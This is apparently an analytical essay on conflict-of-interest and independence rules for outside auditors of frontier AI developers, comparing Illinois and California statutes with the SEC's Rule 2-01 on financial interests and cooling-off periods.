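A developer may also satisfy the Illinois Act by following a federal law that the agency has designated as equivalent. One condition is that the federal law requires independent audits on terms "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" those of Illinois. A bill called the FRONTIER Act is pending in Congress. If Congress enacts an audit requirement with weaker conflict-of-interest rules than Illinois has, the agency will have to decide whether the two are close enough. Section 10(d) contains so little that this standard would not be hard to meet.

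### What California requires

California's governor approved AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. The law regulates the auditor, whereas Illinois regulates the company that hires the auditor. California's Government Operations Agency must set up a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering.

The Act covers an audit if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. It doesn't require anyone to commission one. Its definition may miss some of the most important work outside evaluators do. For example, if a developer invites an evaluator to test whether an unreleased model could help someone build a weapon, the test might not assess compliance with any state law. But California already requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and comply with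 them, so an evaluator checking whether the promised safeguards are in place would probably be doing a covered audit, even if it ran many of the same tests.

The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), contains four rules about ties to the client.

- An auditor may not do the audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count by itself.
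- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, including any system, control or assessment that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.
- A person working on the audit may not seek, discuss or accept a job with the client while taking part in it.
- An auditor may not assign a person to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a post with material responsibility for the subject of the audit, or who materially took part in it there.

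The first of these is a general standard resembling paragraph (b) of Rule 2-01. It covers more kinds of ties than the Illinois ban but is less strict about each. The SEC supplements its general standard with a long list of bright-line rules, but California has no such list for financial ties. An evaluator with a small stake in a developer has to judge for itself whether the stake would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and officials might not review the question until someone complains. The legislature also didn't specify whose expectation counts, whereas the SEC named a reasonable investor who knows the facts.

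The self-review rule is stricter, and it matters for AI evaluators because an organisation that is good at testing models is also a natural choice to design a developer's own tests. Under this rule, an evaluator that built a developer's procedure for measuring hacking ability could not later audit whether the procedure met the law. Illinois would allow that audit. California still lets the same evaluator sell the developer unrelated services, subject to the general standard.

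### How California lost its one-year bar on taking a job

Earlier versions of AB 1405 had tougher employment rules. The version that Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025 would have barred auditors from accepting employment with a client within 12 months of completing an audit. It would also have banned financial interests in the client, except those necessary for the audit.

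In April 2025 the committee she chaired added a bar in the other direction, which stopped people from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) explained the bar as a way to prevent conflicts of interest and referred to a "revolving door" between auditors and the companies they audit. Three months later, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) defended both bars as a way to prevent "possible collusion".

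The bill then sat in the Senate Appropriations Committee for about 13 months, until August 2026. On August 25, the Senate rewrote it on the floor, replacing the bar on taking a job after the audit with the ban on job talks during the audit. The Senate kept the bar on auditing a former employer but narrowed it to people who had worked on the subject of the audit. It also replaced the flat ban on financial interests with the general standard and added the self-review rule. Five days later the Senate passed the new version 29 to 10, and the Assembly agreed to it the same day, 60 to 6. The official summary at the head of the Act leaves out the surviving 12-month bar, so a reader could easily conclude that the Senate had removed both bars.

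The legislature's published analyses don't explain the change. The Assembly's account of the Senate amendments lists the later start date, an exemption for accountants and a limited power to investigate auditors, but doesn't mention the employment bars. The objections that the Assembly and Senate printed don't explain much either. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said AI auditing was too immature for a general framework. A coalition including TechNet, another trade group, said the bill's whistleblower protections duplicated existing law, but those protections stayed in the bill. Anthropic supported the bill.

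Two explanations seem plausible, although neither appears in the published analyses. California law voids most contracts that stop people from working where they like, and the earlier drafts had to expressly override that law to impose the one-year wait. Some legislators may have disliked making an exception to a policy that the state's technology industry depends on. Alternatively, the wait may have become more burdensome as the bill grew. The early drafts covered only audits that a state law required, and the Senate Judiciary Committee observed that no such requirement existed at the time. The August rewrite extended the bill to any audit of the controls needed to comply with state law. The wait, which would have affected almost nobody under the early drafts, would then have applied across a young industry with few experts.

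The old bars also had a drafting flaw. The bill defined an "AI auditor" as a person, partnership or corporation, and a corporation can't accept a job. An employee of an evaluation firm might have argued that the bar applied to the firm and not to her. The enacted version avoids this problem by referring to individuals, though it requires less of them.

The rewrite may also have loosened the rules on other services. From April 2025 the draft had forbidden any financial interest in the client "other than financial compensation for performing an audit". The exception for audit fees suggests that other fees counted as a financial interest. On that reading, auditors could not have sold their clients anything except audits, which is the policy CalPERS and TIAA-CREF wanted for accountants in 2000 and didn't get. The legislators may not have intended this, but the enacted law is hard to read that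 way.

The bill as introduced would have forced auditor rotation by preventing an auditor from auditing the same company more than once. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noticed this in April 2025, treated it as a mistake, and had the author correct it.

### The exemption for accountants

The enacted version of AB 1405 excuses licensed accountants and their firms from all four rules about ties. The law treats them as complying if they follow the state's accountancy statutes, the AICPA's code of conduct and the AICPA's standards for work of this kind. If someone reports an accountant for breaking the Act, the agency refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures.

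There is a reasonable case for letting accountants follow their own profession's independence rules when they audit AI developers. They already have detailed rules, disciplinary bodies and long experience of debating conflicts of interest, none of which AI evaluators can match. A second set of rules for the same job would add cost and might contradict the first. But a large accounting firm and a small laboratory could then audit the same developer under different rules, and one set would come from a professional association that once published *Make Audits Pay*.

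CalMatters lists the Board of Accountancy among the bill's opponents, but the Senate's list of opponents as of August 25, the day the exemption was added, does not include it. The exemption may have resolved the board's objection.

California has better tools than Illinois for enforcing its rules on auditors. The public can report misconduct through the auditor registry, and auditors may not punish employees who report it. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision, and can refer the case to the attorney general. Removal would stop the auditor from selling covered audits in California, which could hurt a small organisation far more than a fine. The agency can also adopt further professional standards on independence, so it could probably bring back a one-year wait, or add a rotation rule, without a new statute. It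 expects the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

AB 1405's main weakness compared with Illinois is secrecy. The auditor gives its report to the client and does not have to publish it or list conflicts of interest in it.

### Independent verification organizations

California's SB 813 became law on the same day as AB 1405. It creates a category of "independent verification organizations", AI auditors that the Government Operations Agency has recognised as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria for recognising them.

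According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest well enough that "financial relationships do not impact" its judgment. It must also consider whether the applicant is free of the assessed company's control and has "no operational or management dependence" on that company. A recognised organisation can charge market rates but, as in Illinois, its pay may not depend on the result. Every year it must report changes in its governance policies or funding that bear on its independence. The agency must consider conflicts of interest when deciding whether to suspend or end an organisation's recognition.

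Apart from the ban on result-based pay, these are mostly instructions to the agency, and their strictness will depend on what the agency writes. The phrase about operational dependence will be especially hard to apply to embedded evaluators. Their staff may work in the developer's offices and run every test on the developer's computers, which is operational dependence in the ordinary sense. A strict reading could exclude the evaluators with the most access, while a loose one would require the agency to find another way to distinguish close access from control by the developer. The working groups that will advise the agency must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts, so the companies under assessment will have a say in the rules.

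An early version of SB 813 would have given a developer a defence against lawsuits over harm from its model if a recognised private body had certified the model. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. In the enacted version, an audit is only evidence that a court may consider, and developers don't have to hire one of these bodies. This makes the scheme less influential, but it may also reduce the pressure on verifiers to be lenient. If a certificate could have protected a company from billions of dollars in damages, developers would have had a strong reason to look for the most accommodating certifier.

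### Voluntary commitments

No statute requires the remaining commitments. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is voluntary. It could gain some legal force if developers and evaluators wrote it into their contracts, because violating it would then be a breach of contract.

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary. A company could have close financial ties to its outside auditor, so the value of this promise depends on how the company chooses the auditor and what other business they do together.

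Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to commit his company to accepting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment. Embedding evaluators improves their access, but it also creates daily contact of a kind that independence rules usually try to limit. The contract would have to specify whether the evaluator's staff may hold the developer's shares, whether the developer may hire them, and whether it can remove someone who asks unwelcome questions.

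California's ban on job talks might suit embedded evaluators well, if their work counts as a covered audit. The ban lasts only as long as the audit, so someone on a two-week audit who wants a job can wait until it ends. For an embedded evaluator, the ban could last for years, because the work continues throughout the placement. A developer's managers will also know embedded evaluators best and may most want to recruit them.

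### One researcher under the different rules

Suppose a researcher helps write a frontier developer's safety framework and leaves in March 2029 with $300,000 of the developer's shares. She joins an evaluation firm, which wants her to work on its audit of the same developer that September.

Illinois would let her take part, but the audit report would have to name her and disclose her conflicts, and the developer would have to publish it. California's 12-month bar would keep her off a covered audit until March 2030, because the framework she helped to write is part of what the firm is auditing. After that, her shares would come under the general standard. Having a shareholder on the audit team is probably itself a relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the firm's objectivity, though the firm might argue that the shares are hers and the standard covers only its own interests.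 If the firm were a licensed accounting practice, the profession's code would apply instead.

In either state, she could accept a job at her old company the morning after the audit ended. In California, she would only have to avoid discussing the job during the audit.

The table compares the three laws and the earlier draft of AB 1405 with Rule 2-01. The row for the enacted version of AB 1405 covers auditors who are not licensed accountants.

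| Instrument | Financial interest | Cooling-off | Other services | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 2-01, for company auditors | Bright line | Bright line | Bright line | Bright line |
| Illinois SB 315 | Bright line for the firm, disclosure only for its staff | Disclosure only, if a recent job counts as a conflict | Absent | Absent |
| California AB 1405, draft of April 2025 | Bright line | Bright line, 12 months before and after the audit | Bright line on one reading, otherwise absent | Absent |
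| California AB 1405, as enacted | General standard | Bright line for 12 months before the audit, absent after it | Bright line against self-review, general standard for the rest | Absent |
| California SB 813 | General standard, with yearly disclosure of funding changes | Absent | General standard | Absent |

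## Bans on financial interests

Under Rule 2-01, the researcher with $300,000 of her old employer's shares could not join the audit until she had sold them. Paragraph (c)(1) of the rule, which covers investments and loans, suits listed companies, whose shares anyone can sell quickly. It is harder to apply to frontier developers. Many of the experts who could judge these developers' models own shares in the companies, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and people who have left a private developer may struggle to sell their shares at short notice.

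### What the ban covers

Under the SEC's general ban, an auditor is not independent if it has any direct financial interest in the client, or an indirect one that is material (large enough to matter), at any point in the year under audit or during the engagement.

A direct interest is a stock, bond, note, option or other security of the client that belongs to the audit firm, a covered person or a member of that person's immediate family. A security held through an intermediary also counts as direct if the holder has a say in the intermediary's investment decisions, or if the intermediary is not a diversified fund and has 20% or more of its investments in the client. An auditor in an investment club whose members vote on each purchase therefore has a direct interest in any client whose securities the club holds.

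An indirect interest is held through an intermediary that the holder does not control, and it breaches the rule only if it is material. The rule sets no general percentage for materiality. In the late 1990s, auditors usually treated a stake below 5% of the holder's net worth as immaterial. The rule is now clearer for diversified funds. If a covered person and their family own 5% or less of such a fund, their indirect interest through it is never material. Almost anyone with an ordinary index fund meets that condition.

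The ban covers loans both to and from the client, since a debtor may want to please the lender and a lender wants the borrower to survive. It also covers loans involving the client's influential officers, directors and shareholders. Exceptions allow ordinary borrowing from a bank, such as a car loan or a credit card balance of up to $10,000. A home mortgage is allowed if the borrower took it out before becoming a covered person, and the SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017) extends the same treatment to second mortgages and home equity loans.

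Four groups of people at an audit firm are covered persons:

- the audit team, including any specialist who advises it on technical questions
- everyone who supervises the audit, influences the audit partner's pay or checks the audit's quality, up to the firm's chief executive
- other partners and managers who have recently given the client ten or more hours of other services, or expect to do so regularly
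- every other partner in the office where the lead partner mainly works.

Immediate family means a spouse or equivalent and any dependents. The holdings of a parent, sibling or non-dependent adult child matter only if that relative controls the client or has reported owning more than 5% of it.

### Why there is no minimum

Allowing small direct holdings would be awkward to administer. If the limit were 5% of net worth, a partner worth $10 million could own almost $500,000 of a client's stock, and the firm would need to know each partner's net worth. A fixed dollar limit would avoid that problem, but a rising share price could push someone over it in the middle of an audit. With a limit of zero, the firm only has to ask whether a person owns the stock.

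A complete ban on owning shares in a client is also a small burden on auditors when the shares trade on an exchange. A partner who has to sell one company's stock can put the money into another's and be about as well off. This is a good reason to be strict about listed companies, but a much weaker one when the owner can't sell.

### Three people with 100 shares each

Suppose an audit firm's Denver office audits a listed manufacturer. Ana leads the audit and owns 100 of the manufacturer's shares. Her husband, Ben, who has never worked for the firm, owns another 100. Carl, a tax partner in Boston who has done nothing for the manufacturer, also owns 100.

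Ana's shares breach the rule because she is on the audit team. Ben's shares breach it too, even if he keeps his money separate from hers, because he is her immediate family. Carl's shares do not breach it because he belongs to none of the four groups. They would if he gave the manufacturer ten hours of tax advice or moved to Denver.

Ana and Ben must sell their shares, but selling doesn't automatically restore the firm's independence for the period in which they owned them. The rule has no general grace period. If Ana had inherited her shares, she would have up to 30 days to sell them once she knew about them and was able to sell. If the manufacturer were a new client, she would have until the firm signed the engagement letter or started work, whichever came first. If Ben had bought his shares without telling her, the firm could keep its independence if it had adequate controls and the couple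 fixed the problem promptly.

The firm must also tell the manufacturer's audit committee in writing about any tie that might reasonably bear on the firm's independence. According to the PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Independence* (2024), some firms left a covered person's ownership and later sale of a client's shares out of these disclosures. If no exception applies, the manufacturer has technically filed accounts that no independent auditor has checked, and it might need another firm to re-audit them.

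### What happened when PricewaterhouseCoopers checked

In January 1999, the SEC censured PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand had merged to form six months earlier (SEC, 1999). The agency had found more than 70 instances in which partners, managers or the firm's own pension fund had bought securities of audit clients. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe of Leading Accounting Firm Finds Ethical Lapses*, accountants in Coopers' Tampa office had owned securities of 44 clients, and PwC had called this "aberrant". The settlement required PwC to investigate itself under an outside lawyer, Jess Fardella.

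*Report of the Internal Investigation of Independence Issues at PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (Fardella, Hollander-Blumoff and colleagues, 2000) found that when PwC asked its staff to report their own violations of the independence rules, 1,885 people reported 8,064. Nearly half the partners, 1,301 out of 2,698, admitted at least one. PwC then examined the financial records of 200 partners chosen at random and found that 77.5% had failed to report something. Altogether, 86.5% of the sample had broken the rules. All 12 regional partners who helped to run the independence programme had violations, and one had 38.

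These numbers exaggerate the danger to audits. The investigators recorded no dollar values and counted each fund separately, so five forbidden funds from one company made five violations. PwC attributed 46% of the reported violations to the merger, which had suddenly put each firm's clients off limits to the other's partners. Most importantly, the old rules covered every partner in the firm, and the vast majority of violations involved clients for whom the person did no work. Of the 200 partners in the sample, 173 had at least one violation, but only two had a violation involving a client, or a client's affiliate, for which they did audit-related work.

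A letter defending PwC in the Journal of Accountancy's *Critical of Special Report* (2000) argued that the vast majority of infractions were minor and would not count under the narrower rules the SEC had just proposed. The sample largely supports this. Still, it is embarrassing that the most common explanation, given for 3,545 violations, was that people had not checked the list of forbidden investments. Only one person admitted to breaking the rules on purpose.

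Fardella and colleagues did not assess whether the violations affected any audits, though they came across no sign of an effect. The SEC let the clients' filings go through as usual in the reported cases it reviewed. The review is therefore strong evidence that partners ignored the ban, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the ban improves audits.

The SEC offered the other large firms protection from enforcement over all but the most serious holdings if they checked their own staff, according to the AICPA's *Report on the Independence Quality Control Systems of the Four Reviewed Firms* (2002). The Journal of Accountancy reported that PwC spent $25 million on a better compliance system. Under Rule 2-01, any firm with more than 500 SEC-registered audit clients is now expected to track its partners' and managers' investments automatically.

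Auditors continued to hold financial interests in their clients. In January 2002 the SEC censured KPMG for auditing a money market fund in which the firm had invested about $25 million of its own money. Thomas Flanagan, a vice chairman of Deloitte, traded in clients' shares and hid the trades from the firm's tracking system. Deloitte sued him in 2008, and he later went to prison for insider trading.

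More recent figures come from the comment forms that PCAOB inspectors send to audit firms about possible deficiencies. The share of forms that raised independence issues rose from 7% in 2021 to 14% in 2023, partly because inspectors were looking harder. Forbidden financial ties accounted for 9% of the independence forms in 2023, or a little over 1% of all forms. Inspectors do not measure how often auditors own their clients' shares, so this figure does not show that rate. The PCAOB staff also reported that firms' own tests had found a "high rate" of managers and partners who had not declared all their holdings. Firms require staff to declare their holdings in every listed company, so the undeclared holdings may not have been in clients, but partners seem to leave out holdings about as often as they did in 1999. The PCAOB's *Good Practices and Other Observations Related to Auditor Independence*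 reports that some firms now ask for declarations every quarter.

The SEC amended the rule in 2020 partly in response to technical breaches with little substance, as Goodwin's *SEC Updates Auditor Independence Rule* (2020) explains. The amendment left the limit on direct investments at zero.

AI evaluators should find it much easier than auditors to know what they may not own. The violations that PwC staff reported involved 2,159 restricted entities. An AI evaluator might need to list only a dozen developers and their parent companies, and few people forget that they own part of a frontier developer.

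### Shares in a private developer

Suppose a former employee of a private developer joins an outside evaluator and still has shares and options from her old job. Under the SEC's test, both are direct interests, and she can't be on the team that evaluates the developer. If the developer won't let her sell, she has to stay off the team until it does.

The SEC anticipated that some people would hold shares they can't sell, but it made few allowances for them. The 30-day limit on a gift or inheritance starts only when the owner is able to sell. A similar allowance covers shares that a covered person's spouse receives as part of a job, but not if the covered person works on the audit or supervises it, because their judgment could then affect it.

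Most ways around the ban would fail. If the researcher put her shares into a blind trust, the trust would have all its money in the developer, far above the 20% limit, and her interest would still be direct. If she promised the shares to charity, she would still own them until she gave them away. If she had borrowed from the developer to buy them, the debt would be a second breach.

The rule is less clear about her colleagues. Carl is exempt because his firm has many offices, but an evaluator may have 40 people on one floor. In a partnership, every partner on that floor would be a covered person. Many evaluators are non-profit organisations without partners or shareholders, and it is unclear from the SEC's text whether a senior researcher who works on other projects is equivalent to a partner. The test should probably be whether the researcher could influence the evaluation, since the SEC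 gave that as its reason for no longer applying the ban to every partner.

### Index funds, cloud companies and chip makers

The table applies the SEC's test to an evaluator who works on the team and holds something other than the developer's own shares.

| What the evaluator owns | Result under Rule 2-01 |
|---|---|
| A vehicle that holds only the developer's shares | Breach |
| A venture fund with 5% of its money in the developer | Breach if the stake is material to the evaluator, or if the evaluator has a say in the fund's investments |
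| A small part of a diversified index fund | No breach |
| Shares in the developer's parent, such as Alphabet when the developer is Google DeepMind | Breach, because the parent counts as the client |
| Shares in a cloud company that has invested in the developer | Breach if the investment is material to the cloud company and gives it significant influence over the developer |
| Shares in a chip maker that only sells to the developer | Not on the list of forbidden ties, so the general standard decides |

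The cloud company is the most awkward case. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, for example, so an evaluator who owns Microsoft shares and is testing an OpenAI model has to determine whether the investment is material to Microsoft and whether it lets Microsoft significantly influence OpenAI. If both are true, owning a single Microsoft share is a breach. Otherwise, the list permits a million dollars' worth. Accountants usually presume significant influence at 20% of the voting shares, but a cloud company may also have influence because the developer depends on its computers. The contract between them may be secret, so the evaluator might not be able to find out whether she is breaking the rule.

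Shares in chip makers pose a different problem. Nvidia's share price depends partly on how much developers spend on chips, and a finding that delayed a big release could conceivably hurt it. The SEC staff list investments in a client's suppliers or customers among the business ties that "may impair" an auditor's independence, so the answer depends on whether a reasonable outsider would doubt the overseer's impartiality. That outsider would probably accept an overseer who owned ten Nvidia shares but not one who had all her retirement savings in Nvidia, and there is no obvious place to draw a line between them.

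Index funds hold a lot of Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet stock, so an evaluator's pension may do better when AI companies do. The SEC exempts diversified funds anyway, and AI overseers should probably have the same exemption, because one evaluation is unlikely to move a broad fund by much and a ban would exclude almost everyone with a pension. A fund that invests only in a few AI companies may not be legally diversified, in which case the tests for direct and material indirect interests would apply to an evaluator who held it.

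### No equity for lead auditors, disclosure for the rest

Brundage and colleagues begin with a principle as strict as the SEC's, that individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess. They relax it in a footnote, under which the lead auditor should own no direct equity in the developer and should disclose any indirect conflicts, but other people involved in the audit could keep their equity if they disclosed it. Several of the listed authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, although being listed does not mean they endorse every claim.

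The argument for the compromise is that excluding everyone with equity could leave too few qualified auditors. This is a serious argument, because a former employee may know which safeguards tend to fail and where a developer's internal tests are weak, and an impartial evaluation that misses the danger is of little use. The SEC had less reason to worry about this because an accountant who sells her shares is just as skilled as before and can start work the next day. However, the argument depends on how many qualified people own no equity or could sell it in time, and the footnote contains no estimate of that number.

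The lead auditor may not decide the result. In an evaluation of whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, for example, the lead auditor might be an experienced project manager, and the only person on the team who can judge the model's answers might be a virologist with $2 million of options in the developer. If she concludes that the answers are harmless, the lead auditor has no real basis for disagreeing. Disclosing her options would give readers reason to doubt that conclusion, but they couldn't check it without another virologist and access to the model.

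Brundage and colleagues consider a version of this problem, in which the lead auditor is a "front" for a subcontractor who does the real work. They answer that this could happen under any conflict rules, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. This answer isn't very convincing. Under Rule 2-01, a shareholder could not avoid the ban by working behind a front, because it covers the whole audit team and the specialists who advise it. Signing might make the project manager more careful, but it would not give her knowledge of virology.

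A better compromise would apply the ban to anyone who designs a decisive test, judges its results or writes the conclusions. Former employees with shares could still explain how the developer's systems work and suggest weaknesses to look for, which is where their inside knowledge helps most. If the virologist were the only candidate, a second expert without shares could review her judgment before the evaluator relied on it. Evaluators and developers would sometimes argue about who had a decisive role. The SEC avoided that argument by covering the whole team, which was practical because auditors were easier to replace.

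### The evaluator's investors and the developer's rivals

The SEC also restricts clients' investments in their auditors. A client may not own any part of its audit firm, and the client's officers and directors may not own more than 5% of the firm's equity. Under this rule, an evaluator could not take start-up money from a developer that it tests.

Shared investors are harder to regulate. Suppose a venture fund owns 15% of an evaluator and 8% of a developer worth a thousand times as much. The fund would lose far more from a damaging report than it could gain from the evaluator's reputation for honesty. If the fund controlled the evaluator, the SEC would treat it as part of the firm, and its stake in the developer would be a breach. At 15%, an oddity of drafting makes the outcome depend on whether the developer is listed. A shareholder of an audit firm may not own more than 5% of a client,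 but the ban applies only if the shareholder has reported the stake on an SEC form meant for holdings in listed companies. If the developer is private, there is no form to file, and the SEC's list of banned interests permits the same stake unless it gives the fund control of the developer. Illinois's ban would probably miss the stake too. The conflict is the same whether or not the developer is listed, so a rule for AI evaluators should count the investor's stake in both cases.

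A non-profit evaluator has no shareholders, but its largest donor might own a large stake in a developer. The ban on investments does not cover gifts, so the general standard would have to cover this case, as it would other kinds of financial dependence.

Rule 2-01 gives even less guidance on investments in a client's competitors. An accountant who audits Coca-Cola may own Pepsi shares without breaching any of the SEC's specific prohibitions, although the general standard requires impartiality both for and against the client. The SEC worried mainly about auditors who are too lenient with their clients, and a company that thinks its auditor is unfairly harsh can complain or hire another.

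Rivalry matters more among frontier developers because there are few of them and a delay of some weeks can be valuable. An evaluator with shares in one developer might gain by delaying a rival's model, or by passing on what she learned while testing it. She might also gain by being lenient, since a frightening report about one company could bring regulation that hurts them all. Banning every such holding would exclude many former employees from testing any frontier model, including people who would be useful critics of their old employer's competitors. For that reason, a small, disclosed stake in a rival seems tolerable. But a researcher with $2 million of OpenAI stock shouldn't decide whether Anthropic's next model is safe to release, even though nothing on the SEC's list would prohibit it.

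## Cooling-off periods between auditor and client

An evaluator who has sold all her shares in a developer may still hope to work there, or may have recently left it and know many of the people she will question. Paragraph (c)(2) of Rule 2-01 covers these employment ties for auditors. Its best-known part is a cooling-off period, a fixed time that must pass before a person may move between an overseer and the company it oversees. For auditors, this period applies only to moves from the audit firm to the client. People moving from the client to the audit firm can start immediately but must stay off some audits.

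### From the audit firm to the client

In 2000 the Independence Standards Board, a private body that then wrote independence rules for auditors of public companies, considered a fixed waiting period before auditors could join a client, but chose a less strict rule. An audit firm could keep a client that had hired one of its people if the firm took steps that would "effectively eliminate" the risk to the audit and was especially careful during the first year.

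Congress chose a fixed waiting period in section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It bars a firm from auditing a public company if the company's chief executive, controller, chief financial officer or chief accounting officer worked for the firm and "participated in any capacity" in the company's audit during the year before the current audit began. The SEC's detailed 2003 rule covered more jobs at the company but fewer of the people who had worked on its audit.

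The cooling-off period now covers jobs with a "financial reporting oversight role". A person has this role if they influence, or are in a position to influence, the contents of the financial statements or anyone who prepares them. Besides the four officers in the Act, the SEC's examples include directors, the general counsel, the treasurer and the head of internal audit. The SEC defined the role by influence because job titles vary between companies. According to SEC staff, a job at a subsidiary can also count if it affects the group's combined accounts.

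Some commenters wanted the cooling-off period to apply only to partners, but the SEC thought the Act clearly did not allow that. It did exempt anyone who spent ten hours or less on the audit, such as a junior who spent a day watching the client count its inventory. The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit's quality cannot use this exemption.

Two other exceptions apply. If an auditor joins an unrelated company that later merges with her old client, she can stay as long as she didn't take the job with the merger in mind and the audit committee knows her history. The audit committee can also approve a hire in an emergency or other unusual situation if it decides the hire is in investors' interest. The SEC expected such approvals to be very rare.

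Another part of Rule 2-01 has no time limit. A former partner or employee of the audit firm who holds an accounting or oversight role at a client must have no influence over the firm and no capital in it. With a small exception for staff who left long ago, the only money she may receive from the firm is a fixed, fully funded pension. Otherwise the client's finance chief might have a personal interest in the auditor's profits twenty years after leaving the firm.

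Section 206 penalises the audit firm, which has to give up the client. The auditor may take any job, and the company may hire her if it finds another auditor. In 2004 Grant Thornton resigned as auditor of Peoples Community Bank after the bank made one of the firm's managers its chief financial officer (Baber, Krishnan and Zhang, 2014, *Investor perceptions of the earnings quality consequences of hiring an affiliated auditor*).

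### How long the year lasts

An auditor can take an oversight role at a client only after the audit firm has completed one whole audit without her. For this purpose, an audit begins the day after the company files its annual report and ends when it files the next one, so the one-year cooling-off period depends on the client's reporting calendar rather than the auditor's last day at work.

In the SEC's example, a company files its annual reports on March 15, 2003, April 5, 2004, and March 10, 2005. An auditor whose last day on the audit was March 24, 2003, worked a few days into a new cycle, so she can't start at the company until March 11, 2005. The table adds two colleagues, using the same method, and assumes that each of them did more than ten hours of work in their final cycle.

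| Last day on the audit | Earliest start in an oversight role | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| March 14, 2003 | April 6, 2004 | Almost 13 months |
| March 24, 2003 | March 11, 2005 | About 23½ months |
| April 5, 2004 | March 11, 2005 | Just over 11 months |

Working ten more days on the audit in March 2003 made the second auditor wait eleven months longer. The third auditor's wait is shorter than the year in the Act, and a cautious lawyer would probably tell the company to wait until April. The SEC accepted this unevenness because commenters had complained that a separate date for each team member would be hard to apply. The unevenness is a reasonable tradeoff for a rule that an audit firm can check against a list of filing dates.

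### From the client to the audit firm

A client's former officer, director or employee may join the audit firm immediately but may not take part in, or be in a position to influence, an audit covering any period in which they worked for the client. A controller who leaves a manufacturer in June 2026 and joins its auditor in July must stay out of the audit of the 2026 accounts but may help audit the 2027 accounts.

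The main danger here is self-review, since the controller would be checking entries she made or approved. The length of her exclusion therefore depends on which accounts she worked on. California instead bars people from auditing a former employer for a fixed 12 months, whichever accounts they worked on.

### Before the move and after it

A move from auditor to client can do harm even before the auditor changes jobs, because an auditor who hopes for an offer has an obvious reason to be agreeable. Jack Atchison was the Arthur Young partner in charge of auditing Lincoln Savings and Loan, which later failed. He wrote several letters to banking regulators and US senators vigorously supporting Lincoln, then became a senior vice president of its parent company. At the congressional hearings, critics said he had behaved as a "proponent of the client's affairs" and not as a public watchdog, the standard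 the Supreme Court had set in a case about his own firm. It's impossible to know whether he would have written the same letters with no job in prospect.

The second harm comes after the move, when the former auditor's old colleagues audit her new employer. The Deloitte partner who had run the audit of Livent, a theatre company, became the company's chief financial officer. Canada's *National Post* complained that someone in that position knows what the auditors look for and can reassure them when they find something odd. At Phar-Mor, a chain of discount drugstores, managers who had worked for the company's auditor, Coopers & Lybrand, used this kind of knowledge to hide a fraud.

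Section 206 targets the second harm. It applies only while the old firm is still the auditor, which is when the friendships and inside knowledge matter. If the client changes auditors, a partner who went easy on it can become its chief financial officer without waiting. The waiting period still discourages leniency indirectly, because most companies don't want to change auditors just to make one appointment. But it doesn't deter an auditor who is willing to wait, or who wants a job at the client with no oversight role.

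A lesser-known provision in Rule 2-01(d) addresses the first harm more directly. The SEC expects an audit firm with more than 500 registered clients to require its partners and other covered persons to promptly report any job negotiations with a client. The firm must then remove the person from the audit immediately and review the work they have already done on it. This applies to jobs at any level of the client. The provision still depends on the auditor disclosing the talks, and people usually start hoping for a job well before they negotiate for it.

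### What happened when companies hired their auditors

Most research on these moves looks for signs of managed earnings in a company's accruals, the part of its profit that has not yet turned into cash, such as sales on credit. Researchers estimate a normal level of accruals for each company and treat the remainder, called abnormal or discretionary accruals, as a sign that managers may have adjusted the numbers. The measure is noisy because an unusual year can produce abnormal accruals even if managers adjusted nothing.

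Menon and Williams (2004), in *Former audit partners and abnormal accruals*, studied companies in 1998 and 1999 whose officers or directors included a former partner of their current auditor. These companies had larger abnormal accruals than others, even compared with companies that had performed similarly. More of them than expected just met analysts' profit forecasts, and fewer just missed. This is roughly the pattern one would see if auditors were overlooking small problems. However, many of the partners may have left their firms years earlier, so the study is a better test of lasting ties than of a one-year wait.

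Research on recent moves is less worrying. In a December 2002 letter to the SEC supporting the new restriction, accounting professor Marshall Geiger reported higher absolute discretionary accruals at companies that hired finance staff from their current auditor. But Geiger, North and O'Connell (2005), in *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Management*, found that changes in accruals generally did not support regulators' concerns. Both results could be right, because a company whose accounts were already aggressive before it hired from its auditor would have high accruals without any change in them.

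Geiger, Lennox and North (2007), in *The hiring of accounting and finance officers from audit firms*, concluded that the cooling-off restriction "may have been unnecessary". A summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, HKUST (2011), gives the main figures. Of 3,176 accounting and finance officers whom companies hired between January 1985 and July 2002, only 193 came directly from the company's own audit firm. Share prices rose by an average of 1.2% around the announcement of those 193 hires, after adjusting for market movements, compared with 0.2% for the whole sample. Discretionary accruals were similar in both groups. The SEC later took enforcement action over misleading accounts at 0.5% of the companies that had hired from their auditor and 3.1% of the others.

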